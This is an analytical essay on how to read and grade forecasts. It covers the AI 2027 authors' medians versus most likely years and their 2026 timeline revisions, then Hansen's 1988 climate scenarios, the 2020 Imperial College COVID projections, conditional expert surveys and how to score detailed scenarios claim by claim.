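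Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the work on *AI 2027*. When the team began its first draft in early 2024, his median for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2027. The AI Futures Project now defines AGI as AI that is at least as good as top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Its history of his forecasts quotes him saying in January 2025 that his median was still 2027, and in February that it was "now in 2028". He made the second statement two months before *AI 2027* came out, so he can't have invented it later to excuse a missed forecast.

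In the launch post on Astral Codex Ten, co-author Scott Alexander likewise reported that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, had moved from 2027 to 2028. The team kept the story in 2027 because that was still his most likely year, and because "it would be annoying to change". Kokotajlo has since said that the team considered setting the story a year later, but this would have taken a lot of time without changing any of its implications.

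Kokotajlo's median of 2028 and most likely year of 2027 together imply that he gave the explosion at least a 25% but less than a 50% chance of happening by the end of 2027. The upper limit follows from the median, which means that he put the chance below 50% by the end of 2027 and at least 50% by the end of 2028. The lower limit also depends on the most likely year. If his chance by the end of 2027 had been below 25%, then 2027 alone would have had less than 25%, and so would 2028, because he thought it less likely than 2027. The total by the end of 2028 would then have been below 50%, which contradicts his median.

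The launch post put the other team members' medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s, without separate figures for Alexander, Thomas Larsen or Romeo Dean. The AI Futures Project's history gives Eli Lifland's median as 2031, and he gave the same year in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. Both statements date from 2026, but they fit the launch post's range. Alexander suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning roughly a one-in-five chance of things going at least that fast. That can describe the team as a whole, but it understates Kokotajlo's own probability.

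The *AI 2027* website (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) was less explicit. It called the story a "best guess" and also "one of many possible futures". It compared the task to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go, but added, "Our goal is predictive accuracy." According to Kokotajlo, the later median was in the first footnote, which is attached to the "best guess" sentence.

The introduction now says that 2027 was the authors' most likely year and that their medians were "somewhat longer". That note is dated 22 November 2025, so it isn't evidence of what readers saw in April. It also links to a forecast from January 2026, so someone apparently edited it later.

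The most likely year can also differ from the year reached by assuming the most likely next step each time. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the method as imagining the most plausible next development at each step. It warns that this leads to the planning fallacy, underestimating how long projects take. Suppose a project has eight steps, each with an independent 25% chance of a one-year delay. The most plausible outcome at every step is no delay, but the chance of no delay at all is about 10%, and the median total delay is two years.

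Lifland pointed out in the AXRP interview that the same method can make a story too uneventful. If each month has a 3% chance of an extraordinary event, the most likely outcome in any given month is that none happens. But the chance of at least one over three years is about 67%.

### The coverage in January 2026

In January 2026 the AI Futures Project complained that newspapers had implied its authors were confident of 2027. The complaint fits *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), an article in the business magazine Inc., which says Kokotajlo predicted that the world would end in April 2027. In the project's story, superintelligence arrives in December 2027. The AIs kill nearly everyone in only one of the two endings, in 2030. Inc. therefore got both the date of the event and Kokotajlo's confidence in it wrong.

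The complaint is weaker against the Guardian, whose report the Irish Examiner carried. The report said that 2027 was a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had longer timelines. It also quoted Kokotajlo saying that the team's timelines had been "longer than 2027 when we published" and had since lengthened slightly.

The Guardian nevertheless made the second mistake on the project's list by comparing the old most likely year with a later figure of a different kind. It gave the early 2030s as the new date for autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence. These dates apparently came from the project's new forecasting model, run with every input at its median.

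The inputs were Lifland's estimates, not Kokotajlo's. The model's website opened with them because Lifland was its first author, and the text beside the graphs identified them as his. Journalists still attributed the results to Kokotajlo, who is better known. Kokotajlo's median for automated coding at the time was late 2029. After the articles appeared, the project changed the website to open with his estimates.

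The table shows the press comparison alongside comparisons that use the same measure throughout. The AI Futures Project treats a year given without a more specific date as the middle of that year, and the shifts in the medians follow that convention.

| | April 2025 | Early 2026 | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's most likely year for AGI | 2027 | 2028 or 2029 | 1–2 years |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2½ years |
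| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3½ years |
| Press comparison for superintelligence | 2027, most likely year | 2034, model run with Lifland's inputs | 7 years |

The newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later, but they made Kokotajlo's change look nearly three times as large as it was. The new most likely year in the table is the least certain figure because it comes from Lifland's recollection in the interview. In the same interview, Lifland put his own shift at one to three years, which is less than the recorded shift for AGI.

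The project wrote to the publications. Only one replied, and it denied that anything in its article was wrong.

### How far the authors invited the misreading

Far more people see a title than a footnote, and this title included a year. A reader who also saw "best guess" and "predictive accuracy" on the opening page had good reason to take 2027 as the date the authors expected. Lifland told AXRP that people focused on the date more than the team had anticipated, and that the name had definitely contributed. The AI Futures Project also conceded that comparing the figures properly was "tricky", because it had not reported its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently.

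One critic argued online that, with Kokotajlo's median at 2028 and Lifland's at 2031, the obvious year to choose was 2029 or 2030. He said that choosing the most likely year instead felt "a bit disingenuous". He feared that if 2027 passed quietly, the public would dismiss the authors and miss their point. Another commenter replied that people who think something dangerous might happen very soon should warn others, even if they think it less than 50% likely.

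A co-author answered that a most likely year is a fair choice if it falls roughly between the 15th and 85th percentiles and the authors are open about using it. He said the story was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view rather than a compromise, but granted that it would have been reasonable to push for a date between the authors' views. Kokotajlo said he had told a New York Times journalist that his median differed from his most likely year, and hadn't expected people to make so much of it.

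By that co-author's own test, 2027 passes on probability but does poorly on openness. The median was public, but someone who read only the main text of the website could easily miss it. That is a fair criticism of the presentation, but it doesn't mean the authors thought AGI was more likely than not to arrive by 2027.

### Different milestones and raw model output

In early 2026 Lifland's median was 2032 for an automated coder, 2035 for AGI and 2036 for superintelligence. An automated coder is AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Superintelligence requires a lead over the best human at least twice as large as the best human's lead over the median human. Two newspapers could therefore quote 2032 and 2036 and both report him correctly. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, lists other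 events people may mean when they talk about AI timelines, including the point when humans can no longer change the outcome and the point when everyone is dead.

Milestones can also change between editions of a forecast. In April 2025 Lifland gave a median of 2030 for a "superhuman coder", while the 2032 figure is for the automated coder. Because the automated coder is easier to achieve, his median for either milestone must have moved later by at least two years, and probably by more. The project's history of Kokotajlo's AGI medians also combines different events. The 2020 entry refers to a "point of no return", the 2023 entry to automating 99% of remote jobs, and the April 2025 entry to the intelligence explosion.

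Subtracting the median dates of two events doesn't give the median time between them. Lifland's medians for the automated coder and AGI were three years apart, but his median for the time between the two events was about 1.25 years. To see why, suppose an invention needs two stages, one after the other, each with a constant yearly chance of finishing and a median of five years. The median time to finish both is about 12 years, not 10, because a stage can take decades longer than its median but at most five years less.

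For similar reasons, running a model with every input at its median may not give the median of the model's results. To find that median, modellers run the model thousands of times with randomly drawn inputs and take the middle date. The AI Futures Project reports the two figures separately and says they sometimes differ significantly.

Even the median of all those runs is only what the model implies. The two versions of the April 2025 model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for the superhuman coder, but Lifland's overall median was 2030 because he thought the model might have left something out. In January 2026, his overall date for the automated coder was about 1.5 years later than the new model's, but his date for AGI was about 1.5 years earlier because he thought the model's later stages were too slow. A critic therefore can't work out his overall forecasts by adding a fixed number of years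 to the model's output.

Brendan Halstead, another forecaster on the project, adjusted his probabilities instead. In August 2026, the model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 using his inputs. He thought this was too confident and lowered it to 60%.

### The revisions of 2026

Three months after the newspapers reported a delay, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. It moved Lifland's median earlier by a similar amount.

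Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that their dates had become only slightly earlier. Their method changed more. They had previously extrapolated the length of coding tasks AI can complete, but now gave most weight to how much AI speeds up programmers.

In the simplest version, Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making coding twice as fast, a gain of 1 over normal speed. An automated coder would make it 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. Getting from 1 to 19 takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. At his estimate of five months per doubling, the milestone arrives after about 21 months, in May 2028. His overall forecast followed the full model but was one month earlier.

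From August the dates were also conditional on nobody slowing development. The project's earlier documents had left unclear whether the same condition applied to their dates, so it may account for part of any difference between older and newer dates.

The next revision was much larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August Kokotajlo had given this an even chance of happening before 2029, and Lifland's previous median was about 2030. The main reason for the revision was a report by METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimating that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI. Even with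 Kokotajlo's inputs, the August model had given less than a 4% chance of as much AI-driven acceleration as this implied.

The November post made a stronger claim than the original forecast, although its full title says that it "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", which suggests a return to that forecast. In April 2025 even Kokotajlo thought an intelligence explosion by the end of 2027 less likely than not. In November 2026 all the authors thought that the AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave AGI a 35–65% chance before 2028. Recording both forecasts as "2027" would hide this large change of view.

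The title is again more confident than the text. It uses "will happen", although the authors' own figures imply a substantial chance that 2027 ends without AGI.

Others disagreed with the new numbers. The blogger thezvi put the chance of the AI researcher arriving in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data on real work inside OpenAI and Google showed AI completing much shorter tasks than such forecasts imply.

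### Reconstructing a median from one probability

The longest comparisons of Kokotajlo's views start in 2018, when he gave a 30% chance of human-machine intelligence parity by 2040 on the forecasting site Metaculus. In its history, the AI Futures Project writes that this "maybe means something like 2070 median?" It interprets his early 2020 forecast of 40% by 2040 as a median of perhaps 2050. The uncertainty in these interpretations is easily lost when the medians are plotted on a graph.

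A 30% chance by 2040 shows only that his median was later than 2040. Getting a date requires assuming how he spread the other 70%. The simplest assumption is that the chance was the same every year. If h is the yearly rate, then e^(−22h) = 0.7 over the 22 years from 2018 to 2040, which makes h about 1.6%. The median wait is ln(2)/h, or about 43 years, which gives 2061. Other assumptions give quite different dates.

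| Assumption | 30% by 2040, stated in 2018 | 40% by 2040, stated in early 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, with the spread used in the worked example | 2051 | 2044 |
| Constant yearly chance | 2061 | 2047 |
| The AI Futures Project's reading | 2070 | 2050 |
| 40% chance that it never happens, otherwise a constant yearly chance | 2075 | 2053 |

The answers for 2018 span 24 years. A forecaster who thought there was more than a 50% chance of the event never happening would have no median year. The answers for 2020 span only nine years, because 40% is closer to 50%, so less has to be assumed to reach the median.

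The choice also affects how much he seems to have changed his mind. The record shows only that he raised one probability from 30% to 40%. On the project's reading, his median moved 20 years earlier between 2018 and 2020. It moved 14 years earlier if we assume a constant yearly chance, and seven years earlier if we assume the lognormal.

Lifland's forecasts from July 2022 can test these methods because he gave both a probability of about 20% by 2036 and a median of about 2050. A constant yearly chance based on the 20% alone would put his median at about 2064, some 14 years too late, because he evidently thought the yearly chance would rise for a while. The lognormal with a spread of 0.8 gives 2049, almost exactly right. But this one success doesn't justify applying Lifland's spread to Kokotajlo, who may have had a much longer tail in mind.

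A careful entry for 2018 would therefore read, "30% by 2040 for human-machine intelligence parity; median not stated." Anyone who needs a longer series can compare the chance by 2040 in later forecasts, if their milestones are similar enough. If a graph has to show a median for 2018, it should show a range and label each end with the assumption that produced it.

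## Checking a conditional forecast

A conditional forecast should count as right or wrong only if its condition held, so a reviewer has to establish whether it did before checking the predicted result. Likewise, if two people bet on a race on the understanding that the track will be dry, and it rains, each takes back their stake.

### Three cases

Suppose a consultant says that if the national regulator lets machines read chest X-rays without a doctor, machines will be reading 90% of the country's chest X-rays five years later. If the regulator gives full approval in 2030, the condition is met, and the share they read in 2035 will show whether she was right.

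If the regulator refuses, the forecast is void, like the bet. Formal logic is a poor guide here because logicians usually treat "if P, then Q" as true whenever P is false. A scorer who did the same would give full marks to anyone who chose a condition that was never going to be met.

The condition may also be only partly met. If the regulator approves the machines only for patients under 50, a checker can still test the claim on those patients' films. If it approves them for everyone in 2030 but withdraws approval in 2033, the checker has three years of data, which are useful only if the consultant said how quickly she expected the machines' share to grow.

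Even a void forecast may contain a testable claim. The consultant evidently believes that approval leads to rapid adoption. If her own regulator refuses approval but a neighbouring country's grants it, the neighbour's hospitals provide some evidence about that belief, though a country that approves early may also have hospitals that are keener to adopt the machines. A forecast that links two quantities is easier to test. If she had said that the machines' share would rise by 5 points for every 10% fall in price, a checker could test the forecast whatever happened to prices.

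The condition needs as clear a definition as the event. It is safer to decide whether the condition held before looking up the outcome, because a checker who favors the forecaster will be inclined to decide that it didn't hold if the forecast missed and that it did if the forecast was right. If the forecaster gave the condition a probability, a checker can grade that as a separate forecast.

### Hansen's three scenarios

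In June 1988 the climate scientist James Hansen, who directed NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, testified at a US Senate hearing, *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change* (Hansen, 1988). He said that global warming had begun and showed his group's climate model projections for three scenarios of future greenhouse gases. Each scenario implied a different forcing, which is the extra heating of the Earth in watts per square metre.

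In scenario A, forcing grew exponentially and no large volcano erupted. In scenario B, forcing grew roughly in a straight line, and a large volcano erupted in 1995, which would cool the Earth for a few years. Scenario C resembled B until 2000, when greenhouse gases stopped increasing.

The scientific paper behind the testimony loosely ranked the scenarios. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2019) quote it in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*: scenario A "must eventually be on the high side of reality", B "is perhaps the most plausible of the three", and C assumed a more drastic cut in emissions than people had generally imagined. But Hansen told the senators that the scenarios ranged from "business as usual, which is scenario A" to "draconian emission cuts" in C.

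Patrick Michaels, a climatologist at the University of Virginia, showed only scenario A when he testified to Congress in 1998. He did so again that November when he debated Hansen in New York. The transcript of the debate appeared as *A public debate on the science of global warming* (Hansen and Michaels, 2000). Michaels said that scenario A had projected 0.45°C of warming over ten years, but that the world had warmed by only 0.11°C.

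Michaels did state a condition when he told the audience that this was the forecast "if we did nothing". Governments had done little about carbon dioxide by 1998, and Hansen had called Scenario A business as usual, so Michaels could argue that the condition had held and the forecast had failed.

Hansen replied that B was the main scenario in his testimony. He said that actual greenhouse gases had followed B and C almost exactly and that the world had warmed slightly more than B projected. He later wrote an article answering the novelist Michael Crichton, who had written that the 1988 prediction was 300% too high. In it, Hansen accused Michaels of erasing B and C from the graph. The 300% presumably comes from Michaels's figures, since 0.45 is about four times 0.11.

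The record partly supports each side. Hansen showed the Senate maps of future temperatures based on scenario B, which he called "intermediate". But *Thoughts on Hansen et al 1988*, a post on the blog Climate Audit, pointed out that in the paper's graphs scenario A was the solid line and the only one that ran to 2050. The paper called scenario B "perhaps the most plausible", and Hansen left out "perhaps" when he later quoted it.

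Some of his 1988 figures also seem to have drawn on Scenario A. He told the senators that by the 1990s Washington would have a 55% to 70% chance of a hot summer, but in the 1998 debate he gave the chance as 50% to 60% for Scenarios B and C.

Michaels misrepresented the forecast by leaving out Scenario B, which Hansen thought more plausible than Scenario A. Whether Scenario A's own condition held is a separate question, and the answer depends on whether the condition is taken from the scenario's label or from the model's inputs. The label, "business as usual," arguably described the ten years after 1988, but the gas concentrations that Hansen's group fed into the model did not. The concentrations are the condition to check, because the model's output depends on them and would have been the same under any label. Hansen is still responsible for describing the condition differently to senators.

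Michaels did not believe that slower growth in carbon dioxide could cut the model's warming from 0.45°C a decade to 0.25°C. He said that in scenario A people would have added about 2.75 watts per square metre by 1995, and that the slower growth had removed only about 0.13, less than 5%. But the 2.75 watts had built up since the Industrial Revolution, and according to Hansen the total was already close to two watts when his group first calculated it in the 1970s. The 0.13 watts removed is about a sixth of the growth since then, and it covers only carbon dioxide.

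### What separated A from B

Both men argued as if A and B differed mainly in how fast emissions grew. Ten years later, in *Hansen Scenarios A and B* (2008), Steve McIntyre, who ran Climate Audit, checked the gas concentrations behind each scenario. He found that carbon dioxide was almost the same in both, and close to the real figure, until about 2006. Exponential growth and straight-line growth had not yet had time to diverge.

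The early gap came from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. To account for several minor trace gases in scenario A, Hansen's group doubled the amounts of the two main CFCs. Scenarios B and C included nothing for them. The doubling applied to past concentrations as well as future ones, so A was already ahead of B by 1990. The paper mentioned this only in the fine print, and another passage implied that the scenarios had identical CFC levels until 1990.

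In the years that Michaels and Hansen argued about, scenario A's condition therefore depended largely on whether the minor gases would heat the Earth as much as the two CFCs, and little on whether anyone cut emissions. McIntyre thought that Michaels should have shown all three scenarios, and that Hansen shouldn't have called A "business as usual" in 1988 or claimed in 1998 that B was the one he had used.

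McIntyre went too far in saying that the dispute between A and B came down "entirely" to these gases. As Hansen pointed out, Scenario B also included a volcanic eruption in 1995, while A included none. Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, so A's condition of no eruptions was not met either.

McIntyre worked from files posted by Gavin Schmidt, a climate modeller at Hansen's institute, and was already revising his post after comments from Schmidt. In his own post, *Hansen's 1988 projections* (Gavin Schmidt, 2007), Schmidt had mentioned in passing that scenario A included a little extra forcing for minor CFCs. He found that the growth in forcing since 1984 was about 10% too high in scenario B, more than 50% too high in A, and more than 25% too low in C.

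Schmidt's results for 1984 to 2006 showed scenario B closely matching observed temperatures. It warmed by 0.24°C a decade, and two sets of observations gave 0.24°C and 0.21°C. But scenario C also warmed by 0.24°C a decade, although its greenhouse gases stopped increasing in 2000. If two scenarios with such different conditions give the same trend over 22 years, we could learn very little from Michaels's ten years. Schmidt himself noted that random weather can hide large differences in forcing over a short period.

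### Warming per unit of forcing

Hausfather and colleagues wanted to test climate models separately from their authors' guesses about emissions. They collected 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001, including Hansen's three, and compared each with what happened from its publication until 2017 or until the projection ended. They first compared the warming itself, then the warming per unit of forcing, using this formula:

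implied TCR = F₂ₓ × ΔT/ΔF

ΔT is the change in the average temperature of the Earth's surface, in degrees Celsius. ΔF is the change in forcing caused by people, in watts per square metre. F₂ₓ is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, which they set at 3.7 watts per square metre. TCR, the transient climate response, is how much the world has warmed by the time gradually rising carbon dioxide reaches double its starting level. They got ΔT/ΔF by fitting a straight line to temperature against forcing.

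Suppose a model projected 0.75°C of warming based on an expected 1.5-watt increase in forcing. Forcing then grew by only 1 watt, and the world warmed by 0.5°C. The projected warming was 50% too high because the forcing assumption was wrong, but the model got the relation between forcing and warming right. Both the model and the world warmed by 0.5°C per watt, which implies a TCR of 3.7 × 0.5, or 1.85°C.

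On warming alone, 10 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations, four were too warm and three were too cool. On implied TCR, 14 of the 17 were consistent. "Consistent" means that the 95% confidence interval for the difference between model and observation included zero. A wide interval is more likely to include zero, so a projection could be consistent without being close to the observed value.

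The number of consistent projections rose from 10 to 14 because five became consistent after the adjustment and one, published by J. Murray Mitchell in 1970, stopped being so. Mitchell's projection had the temperature about right because it combined too much warming per watt with too little forcing. The average skill score was 0.69 on both measures, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than predicting no change. The 17 projections were not all independent tests, since three of them came from Hansen's 1988 model.

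The figures for Hansen's scenarios, from 1988 to 2017, are:

| | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in forcing, compared with observations | 97% faster | 27% faster | Slower, with almost none after 2000 |
| Warming | Too high | Too high, by about 54% | Too low |
| Skill score on warming | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Implied TCR | Consistent | Consistent | Too high |
| Skill score on implied TCR | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.28 |

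Scenario B no longer looks as good as it did to Schmidt in 2007. Hausfather and colleagues had eleven more years of data, started the comparison in 1988 instead of 1984 and used newer estimates of forcing. They attribute much of B's excess warming to forcing that was too high, particularly from methane and from halocarbons, the family of gases that includes CFCs.

Forcing doesn't account for all of B's excess warming. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives about 1.21, so by this rough arithmetic B still warmed about a fifth too much per watt. The uncertainties are large enough that this counts as consistent, but it fits a concession by Hansen. He called B's close match with temperatures up to about 2005 "fortuitous", because his 1988 model warmed by 4.2°C in the long run for a doubling of carbon dioxide and his best estimate had since fallen to about 3°C.

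Of Hansen's three scenarios, C scores best on temperature alone, but its condition failed. It assumed drastic cuts in emissions, and greenhouse gases kept increasing after 2000. A critic who judged the scenarios only by their temperatures would therefore give C the most credit despite its failed condition.

The adjustment doesn't work for scenario C, in which forcing levels off. Hausfather and colleagues assume that warming keeps pace with forcing, which is reasonable if forcing grows steadily in both the model and the world. But oceans take decades to warm up, so temperatures keep rising for a while after forcing stops growing. Suppose a model warms by 0.2°C while forcing grows by 0.4 watts, then by another 0.1°C while forcing stays flat. The warming per watt rises from 0.5°C to 0.75°C, although the model hasn't changed. The same model should give roughly the same implied TCR in all three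 scenarios. It didn't for C, so C's failure on this measure is weak evidence against the model.

Schmidt was one of the paper's authors and had once described Hansen as his boss, so he was hardly a neutral judge, though the data and code are public. In a blog post about the paper, *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (Gavin Schmidt, 2019), he admitted that the correction works badly for C. He also wrote that 14 of the 17 projections were "statistically indistinguishable from what actually occurred", but that count is after the adjustment. Without it, 10 of the 17 were consistent with the warming that occurred.

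### Objections to the adjustment

Ross McKitrick, an economist, argued that the paper's comparison made the models look more accurate than they were. When he removed the estimated effects of volcanoes and El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, from one set of observations, the trend since 1988 fell from 0.20°C to 0.15°C a decade. Scenario B's trend of 0.28°C was significantly higher than this adjusted trend, while Scenario C's 0.12°C was not significantly different from it.

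McKitrick justified removing the Pinatubo eruption from the observations by saying that climate projections don't simulate such eruptions. But scenarios B and C included one in 1995, and he appears to have left it in, so his comparison with those scenarios would not be like for like. His point is fairer for scenario A, which had no eruption.

McKitrick's other objection concerns the fitted line. He found that forcing drifts over time in a way that temperature, once its trend is removed, does not. If so, fitting one directly to the other can make an estimate look far more precise than it is. He instead compared yearly changes in each. Hansen's three scenarios then gave implied TCRs of 1.5°C, 1.9°C and 2.4°C, and the intervals for the real world were so wide that they included zero. The models still didn't differ significantly from observations, but he said this meant little because almost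 any model would pass. If he is right, the record is too short to confirm or refute the models on this measure.

Nic Lewis, another critic of climate models, pointed out that the earliest projections counted only carbon dioxide, although total forcing since 1970 has grown more than 50% faster than forcing from carbon dioxide alone. He argued that a model that got the temperature right while leaving out so much heating must have been too sensitive. Hausfather and colleagues partly agree, reporting that several models from the 1970s had implied TCRs at the high end of the observed range. They explain that these models left out the time oceans take to warm.

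Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist, raised a different kind of objection in a comment under Schmidt's 2019 post. He thought it irrelevant which scenario Hansen had favoured and pointless to blame him for failing to foresee energy use and policy. But he said that the forecasts still "ran hot", and that verification should compare them with the temperatures that followed. His 2008 claim that real temperatures lay outside Hansen's range doesn't fit the longer record, in which they fall between scenarios B and C. The rest of his objection is sound if the question is how useful the projections were to someone planning for the weather of 2017. That person needed to know the temperature, and a projection with 54% too much warming was a poor guide, whatever caused the error. The implied TCR is more useful to someone deciding whether to trust the model's physics.

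### A warning that people act on

Hansen's conditions failed mostly for reasons unrelated to his forecast. On 16 March 2020, Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London published a report on COVID-19 that may have helped make its own condition false. They estimated that the epidemic would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain if there were no control measures and people did not spontaneously change their behaviour, a scenario they called unlikely.

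The report also estimated deaths under other policies. Isolating cases, quarantining their households and protecting the elderly would roughly halve deaths, to about 250,000. A much stricter package that added school closures and social distancing for everyone would keep them between 8,700 and 39,000 over two years, at the report's central estimate of how fast the virus spread. The total depended on how quickly the government brought in the measures each time cases rose.

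Britain locked down a week after the report came out. Two days later Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that deaths would probably stay below 20,000. Deborah Birx, who coordinated the White House's response, then said at a briefing that the British figure had been adjusted from half a million to 20,000. But the two figures were for different policies, and 20,000 was well within the range the report had given for the stricter policy. People still say that Ferguson predicted half a million deaths, usually as an example of a wild overestimate.

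Only the claim about 20,000 can be graded, because its condition more or less held. It was too low, since the official count for the United Kingdom had passed 40,000 by the end of June.

Nobody can grade the forecast of 510,000 deaths directly, in Britain or anywhere else. Sweden imposed far fewer restrictions, but it limited gatherings and many Swedes chose to stay at home, so it didn't meet the condition either. A checker can still test parts of the calculation. The report assumed that about 0.9% of infected people would die, and its model projected that about 81% of the population would catch the virus. Antibody surveys and death records provide evidence on the first number. The second is much harder to test because it depends on people carrying on as normal while hospitals fill up.

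A warning of this kind can also protect its author from being proved wrong. If she forecasts a million deaths and people stay at home, she can say that the warning worked, but she could say the same if she had forecast ten million. The low death toll is equally consistent with a good forecast and an absurd one, so evidence for her forecast has to come from elsewhere, such as the tested parts of her calculation or her figures for the policy that governments chose.

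### A median that assumes arrival

In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about the future, published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert's date for AGI was 2050, but the question assumed that AGI would arrive before 2100. The median expert gave that assumption an 80% chance of being true.

AGI can't arrive by 2050 without arriving before 2100, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly:

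0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

A reader who takes 2050 as the experts' unconditional median therefore overstates their confidence by about ten percentage points. The unconditional median is the later date by which the conditional chance reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. If the conditional probability remaining after 2050 were spread evenly over the years to 2100, that date would be about 2062, or sooner if the earlier years were more likely.

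The 40% is approximate, because multiplying a panel's medians doesn't necessarily give the median of the experts' overall chances. Suppose three experts give AGI chances of 60%, 80% and 95% of arriving before 2100. If it does arrive by then, they give chances of 20%, 70% and 50%, respectively, that it arrives by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, whose product is 40%. But the experts' overall chances of AGI by 2050 are 12%, 56% and 47.5%, with a median of 47.5%. If the same conditional answers had come in the order 50%, 20% and 70%, the median overall chance would have been 30%. Calculating the real panel's median requires the individual answers.

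The condition also makes the forecast harder to check. If AGI arrives in 2040, the condition is met and the checker can record an early arrival immediately. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2051, the checker may have to wait until 2100 to learn whether the condition failed. Anyone who reviews such forecasts in the 2050s and counts only the settled ones will therefore see only early arrivals.

### Dates that assume nobody slows down

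The AI Futures Project's forecast dates from August 2026 assume the fastest feasible development, so Brendan Halstead's 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 leaves out the possibility that governments or companies hold development back.

To get an overall probability, a reader has to supply two numbers that the project didn't. Suppose she puts the chance of a serious slowdown at 25%, and the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 if one happens at 20%. Combined with the project's 60% for no serious slowdown, her overall figure is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2, or 50%. The second term isn't zero because AI can still reach the milestone during a slowdown. It would be zero for a forecast of AGI by 2050 that is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, because if the condition fails, AGI can't have arrived by 2050.

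Companies had begun to hold back. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). The same month, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models again in September.

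Even a few weeks' pause strictly breaks the condition, but voiding every forecast because of it would be excessive. A checker can instead compare the length of the pause with how late the predicted event was. If the leading company stopped training for two months, the pause could explain the whole difference when the automated coder arrives a month after a forecaster's median, but very little of it when the coder arrives three years late.

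It is harder to say how fast development could have gone. Engineers may spend a pause on other useful work, so two months without training may delay progress by less than two months. If a company stops because it can't keep its systems under control, its managers may say that going faster was never feasible. A dated log of which companies paused, for how long, and what work they stopped would help a checker in 2030 more than the companies' later estimates of lost time.

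## Grading a scenario after the fact

A scenario contains many claims, most of them conditional on earlier events in the story. At least one will almost certainly be wrong, so a grader who asks only whether the whole story came true will fail nearly every scenario, good or bad. A grader can learn much more about the author's judgement by grading each claim separately.

### Why detailed stories go wrong

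Ten independent details, each 80% likely, all come true only about 11% of the time. The same is true of ten linked steps if each has an 80% chance once all the earlier ones have happened.

If a forecaster gives each of a scenario's ten steps an 80% chance on its own, the chance that the whole scenario comes true depends on how the steps are connected. They might all succeed or fail together, which would make it 80%, or they might be connected so that at least one always fails, which would make it 0%. Either way, she should expect eight of the ten to come true on average, so two errors are about as many as her probabilities implied.

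A story can seem more probable with added detail, even though the detail makes it less probable. In 1982 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested this on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that Russia would invade Poland and the same suspension would occur. The second group's average estimate was higher, even though its scenario could happen only if the first group's did too. The results, published in 1983, included two similar comparisons. The averages below are geometric means, which reduce the effect of a few large answers.

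| Event in 1983 | Estimate for the event alone | Estimate with a cause added | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet relations suspended | 0.14% | 0.47%, with a Russian invasion of Poland | Forecasters |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | 0.36%, with a dramatic rise in oil prices | Forecasters |
| Flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | 2.2% | 3.1%, with a Californian earthquake causing the flood | Students |

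No forecaster saw both versions of a question, so none of them contradicted themselves. The first group may not have thought of Poland, in which case its 0.14% was too low and the longer description was a useful reminder. Tversky and Kahneman suggest instead that people find it natural to ask how likely a break would be *if* Russia invaded, and that this higher number raises their estimate of both things happening. They accept that scenarios can both stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but warn against using them as the main way to judge probabilities.

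Yudkowsky's *Burdensome Details* uses the same experiment to warn that readers of futurists may accept a large set of unsupported claims because a few central ones sound strong. People grading a scenario can make the same mistake if a few striking hits persuade them to trust the parts that nobody has checked.

### A grading procedure

Suppose a consultant published a short story about radiology in 2012. In the story, hospitals keep their X-rays on computers. In 2018 a program matches radiologists on a set of old X-rays. In 2020 a regulator approves it for use without a doctor, and in 2021 a hospital in Oslo becomes the first to stop having doctors read chest X-rays. Suppose also that these things later happened on the dates below.

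| Claim | Outcome | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals keep X-rays on computers | Already common in 2012 | No credit |
| Program matches radiologists in 2018 | 2019 | Right event, 86% of the predicted pace |
| Regulator approves it in 2020 | 2023 | Right event, 73% of the predicted pace |
| First hospital stops using doctors for chest films in 2021 | 2025 | Right event, 69% of the predicted pace |
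| That hospital is in Oslo | It was in Madrid | Wrong detail |

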